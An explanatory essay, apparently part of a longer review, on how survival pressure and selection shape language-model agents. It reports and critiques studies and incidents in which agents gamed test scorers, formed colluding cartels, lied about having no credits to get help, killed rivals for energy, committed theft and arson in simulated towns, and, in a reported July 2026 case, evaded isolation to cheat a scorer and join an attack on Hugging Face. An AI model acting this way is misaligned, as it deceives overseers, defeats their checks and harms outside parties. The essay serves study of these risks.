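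In another test, an agent with access to every tool did not take over from specialists that had one tool each, at least over a short run of 30 tasks. The agent multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies each.

This selection is partly automatic, because no person has to judge the agents. It is still domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since the agents can't copy themselves and the researchers wrote the rules for copying them. Apart from a starting sum, money enters the economy only through rewards for tasks the researchers chose. People therefore supply the income, though that would change if agents could earn or steal money elsewhere. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects people to have little to offer advanced AIs.

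Competition also produces a kind of cooperation here. An agent earns more if it leaves work that another agent will pay to continue, so it profits from helping the next agent even when the two are unrelated.

The system doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest income, though. Qi and colleagues show mathematically that a malicious agent will go bankrupt if it bids more than it can expect to earn. But payments between colluding agents cancel out, so a cartel can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money overall. The experiments measured how well the agents solved tasks, not whether they cheated or harmed anyone. Many of the coding models described earlier tried to game their tests. If an agent in this economy did so successfully, it would grow rich, and the system would make more agents like it.

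## How do language-model agents behave when survival is at stake?

A researcher can study how danger affects agents in two ways. One is to put an existing agent in danger and watch what it does. The other is to keep a population in conditions where danger determines which agents leave copies, then examine the population many generations later. If someone left pet dogs on an island with little food, their first week would show how hungry pets behave, but it would take many generations to see how the scarcity changed the dogs' inherited traits.

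Nearly all experiments with language-model agents show how a model behaves before any selection for survival has acted on it. A language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then train it further to be helpful. Its weights don't change during these experiments. If an agent kills a rival for food, the tendency came from its training and its instructions, because it has no ancestors that lived or died in the simulated world.

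### Scarcity and poison on a grid

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a 30-by-30 grid, in a setup based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay where it is, gains 50 by stepping on a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to other agents, use 150 units to produce a child, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. At each step, the model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and its own recent notes, then writes its thoughts and next action.

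In the basic version, the instructions gave the agents no goal, not even survival. But they stated that an agent without energy would die, and that agents could attack and kill others to take their energy.

In a world with plenty of food and no attacking or sharing, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that reproduction was one of the few actions available, and a well-fed agent had little else to spend its energy on.

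The researchers then allowed attacks and sharing, and capped the population at 60. Agents running on GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and shared very little. These populations had births and deaths, but every child had the same model and instructions as its parent, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. Putting several models in one world, with each child running on its parent's model, would have made this a selection experiment. An agent that killed a neighbour holding 150 units would then have gained enough units to produce a child.

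The highest attack rates come from a smaller test in which two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that immediately killed the other could survive for about 40 steps by standing still, instead of 20, but would then starve. The agents saw only nearby cells, so they could not rule out food farther away.

In a separate test, a lone agent received instructions to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps, along with a warning that it would have to cross a poisoned area and would die soon after stepping on it. The table gives the proportion of trials in which agents attacked or shared in the first test, and in which they obeyed the instruction in the second.

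| Model | Attacked | Attacked, when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

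All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the averages that Masumori and Ikegami report are consistent with six trials per model, so 83% is probably five trials out of six. GPT-4o attacked less often, in one trial out of six, when it was told that it was a player in a simulation game. If that sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time.

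Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because GPT-4o attacked less when the danger was only a game. But a model that continues whatever story its instructions begin could produce the same result. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive," which would fit a story about survival. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with or without the extra sentence.

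The poison test results make it less likely that a single survival instinct explains the models' behavior. If one did, a model that kills to stay alive should also refuse to die for a treasure. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when it was starving, but usually refused to enter the poison.

An agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure loses nothing by turning back, so refusing the poison may not have been disobedience. Agents from the four models that mostly obeyed moved six or seven cells north on average, compared with about 13 or 14 when the path was safe. This suggests that many of them died before reaching the treasure.

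The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive also goes beyond its results. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test, and both were at least as obedient as the smaller models from the same companies. All eight models are now well over a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing, which is full of people securing food and avoiding danger. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained on different texts. The differences between models suggest that later training matters too.

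They also argue that survival pressure could keep AI systems aligned with society as it changes, if agents that respect people's values get more resources and support. This could work only while people control the resources, and Hendrycks expects them to lose that control.

### An evolved agent and GPT-4o in the same game

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) compares how three agents handle the same dangers in a text adventure generated by a language model. In each scene, the agents choose an action in order to survive. The first agent evolved through NEAT, a method that changes both the structure and the weights of a neural network. The second had a similar probabilistic design but learned through stochastic variational inference, which gradually adjusts a network's estimates without breeding a population. The third was GPT-4o.

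After the simulation, Waldner and Miikkulainen scored how ethical the agents' decisions were. As the scenes became more dangerous, the agents chose unethical actions. The researchers conclude that designing AI systems to put survival first may make unethical decisions more likely.

Evolution can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in agents that hadn't evolved. All three agents shared the aim of surviving and the game itself. NEAT normally selects by a fitness score, so even the evolved agent probably wasn't produced by survival-only selection.

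The game could produce this pattern if dangerous scenes offer fewer ethical options. Suppose a calm scene lets the player buy food, beg for it or steal it, while a dangerous one lets the player only steal it or starve. A player with the same principles in both would then behave worse in the dangerous scene. To find out whether danger itself makes agents less ethical, researchers would need equally dangerous scenes that differ in whether the agent can survive by acting honestly.

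### Crime in a simulated town

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reports on events in a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five separate copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four copies each used a single model for all their agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four.

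Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also propose laws and vote to remove one another. The town's rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

The table's crime counts come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account, and the survival and deception figures come from the paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The last column counts statements by agents that the researchers could confirm were false using the town's records.

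| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 of 10 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 of 10, after about 4 days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10, within 7 days | 0 |

These figures don't support the idea that the agents committed crimes out of necessity. Everyone survived in both the most violent town and the town with no crime. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed almost no crimes and died because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive, even though they had been told in capital letters that they would die without energy. They are a poor example of a survival instinct, whether they lacked the ability or the inclination to stay alive.

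Most of the crimes did nothing to keep an agent alive, either. The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town (the company counts 352): 24 thefts, 55 arsons and the rest apparently punches. Only the thefts brought in credits that could buy energy.

The designers had given punching a use. Each agent had a need called influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, while warning that violence was a crime. The instructions for the "conflict mediator" went further, calling for more conflict, including physical confrontations, and those for the "intel specialist" included taking what it could. But these instructions can't explain the differences between the towns, because all five had the same ten roles.

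The agents' roles also can't be ruled out as an influence on crime. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime rates followed the model rather than the role, and two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. But a third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed only three.

The Claude town had the most confirmed deception, and nearly all of it concerned survival. Agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, when the records showed that they still had some. An automated classifier flagged possible deceptions, including some truthful reports of theft and arson, and the researchers checked the flagged cases against the records. The Claude agents were also the most active voters, casting 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour.

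Emergence AI says that peaceful Claude agents took up intimidation and theft when they lived among other models, and suggests that safe agents can learn bad habits from their neighbours. The effect looks small in the paper's figures. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, of which three were crimes, all by the same agent. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have caused this, but only one run per town was reported, so other differences in how events unfolded could also explain it.

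The "self-destruction" refers to a vote by Mira, one of the two violent Gemini agents in the mixed town. After its relationships and the town's government had broken down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Despite what the headline suggests, Mira was not voting to survive.

Live Science reports the researchers' view that the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to evolve distinct personality traits. The agents had time to build up memories, friendships and grudges, but they didn't evolve in the Darwinian sense. No town ever gained a new agent (the mixed town approved one, but it never appeared), and agents died without leaving copies, so no trait could spread by inheritance.

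Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models over each developer's best. They say one representative run per town can't support a ranking. They ran each version several times and found the same broad outcomes, but the exact numbers varied. The company also says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

### Selecting among language-model agents

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) comes closer to selection, because its simulation removes agents according to what they do. Six agents gather wood, stone and gems on a small grid and deposit them in team projects. They can also sabotage one another. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least so far, which leaves two agents after 40 turns.

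This rule gives agents a reason to harm each other. Suppose the two lowest agents have deposited 20 and 22 units. The one with 20 can escape elimination by depositing 3 more units or by destroying 3 of its rival's. The first choice adds 3 units to the team's total and the second removes 3, but the overseer treats them alike. If the overseer instead kept every agent that had deposited at least 20 units, an agent could no longer save itself by sabotaging a rival.

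No new agents replace the eliminated ones, so this is selection by survival alone. It can change which agents remain, but it can't build up a new trait over generations.

In the economy of language-model agents that Qi and colleagues built, rich agents left altered copies of themselves, but the researchers didn't measure whether the survivors became more willing to harm others. A better test would combine that kind of inheritance with a world like Masumori and Ikegami's. Each child would inherit its parent's written instructions with small changes, and researchers would count how often lines such as "attack when hungry" or "share with your children" spread. Results from simpler agents suggest that the outcome would depend on how much an agent gains by attacking and whether its neighbours are relatives. The language model would also limit what could evolve. If the model rewrites the instructions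 and rarely adds one to kill, selection will have few killers to favour. Such an instruction would also have no effect if the model ignored it.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some language-model agents have acted against their own survival. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on separate cybersecurity tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents worked together on ways to cheat the program that scored their tasks, and about 700 joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

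Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's attempt at its task. Agents took part anyway, and sometimes they crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information. A coordinating agent often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily.

The agents often sacrificed little. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next. If an agent has a 2% chance of success, and an experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each, the agent gives up 0.02 expected successes by taking part and adds one among the others. A recruiter used a similar argument with one agent, telling it that it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds.

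Low stakes don't explain everything, though. Cotra (2026) says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents were often interested in helping their "peers" even when this didn't particularly benefit their own task, and that they did not leave the work to others. She calls this "peer altruism".

This behavior is not evolutionary altruism, because a run leaves no offspring whether it ends early or late. Hamilton's rule, which can explain why clones help each other, doesn't apply, even though many of the agents may have been copies of the same model. The rule describes selection, and none took place among the agents during those few days.

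The agents' generosity also did not extend to outsiders. The experiments supported an effort to cheat, and more than 90% of the agents already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in. Turchin and Burtsev's ravens similarly made way for their kin and attacked strangers, although selection had produced both that behaviour and the markers they used to tell kin from strangers.

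i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, who stresses that they are only hypotheses. One is that training has made models agreeable, so they give in when others keep asking. This fits an agent that first doubted whether an experiment was worth its remaining time, then agreed after repeated encouragement. It fits less well with agents that were eager to help from the start.

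Rubin also suggests that models learned self-sacrifice from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami give the same explanation for why agents killed for food. People write about both, so this explanation can account for either behaviour after the fact but can't predict which one an agent will show.

The remaining possibility is that developers trained some models in groups and rewarded them for shared results. Such training could have favoured agents that gave up their own success for the group, much as Muir's selection of whole cages favoured gentler hens. The METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and Brennan and colleagues point out that its observations can't settle this. They also note that some agents refused to take part or held back. Researchers could test the explanation by giving a model the same requests for sacrifice before and after group training, and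 by varying the agent's chance of succeeding at its own task.
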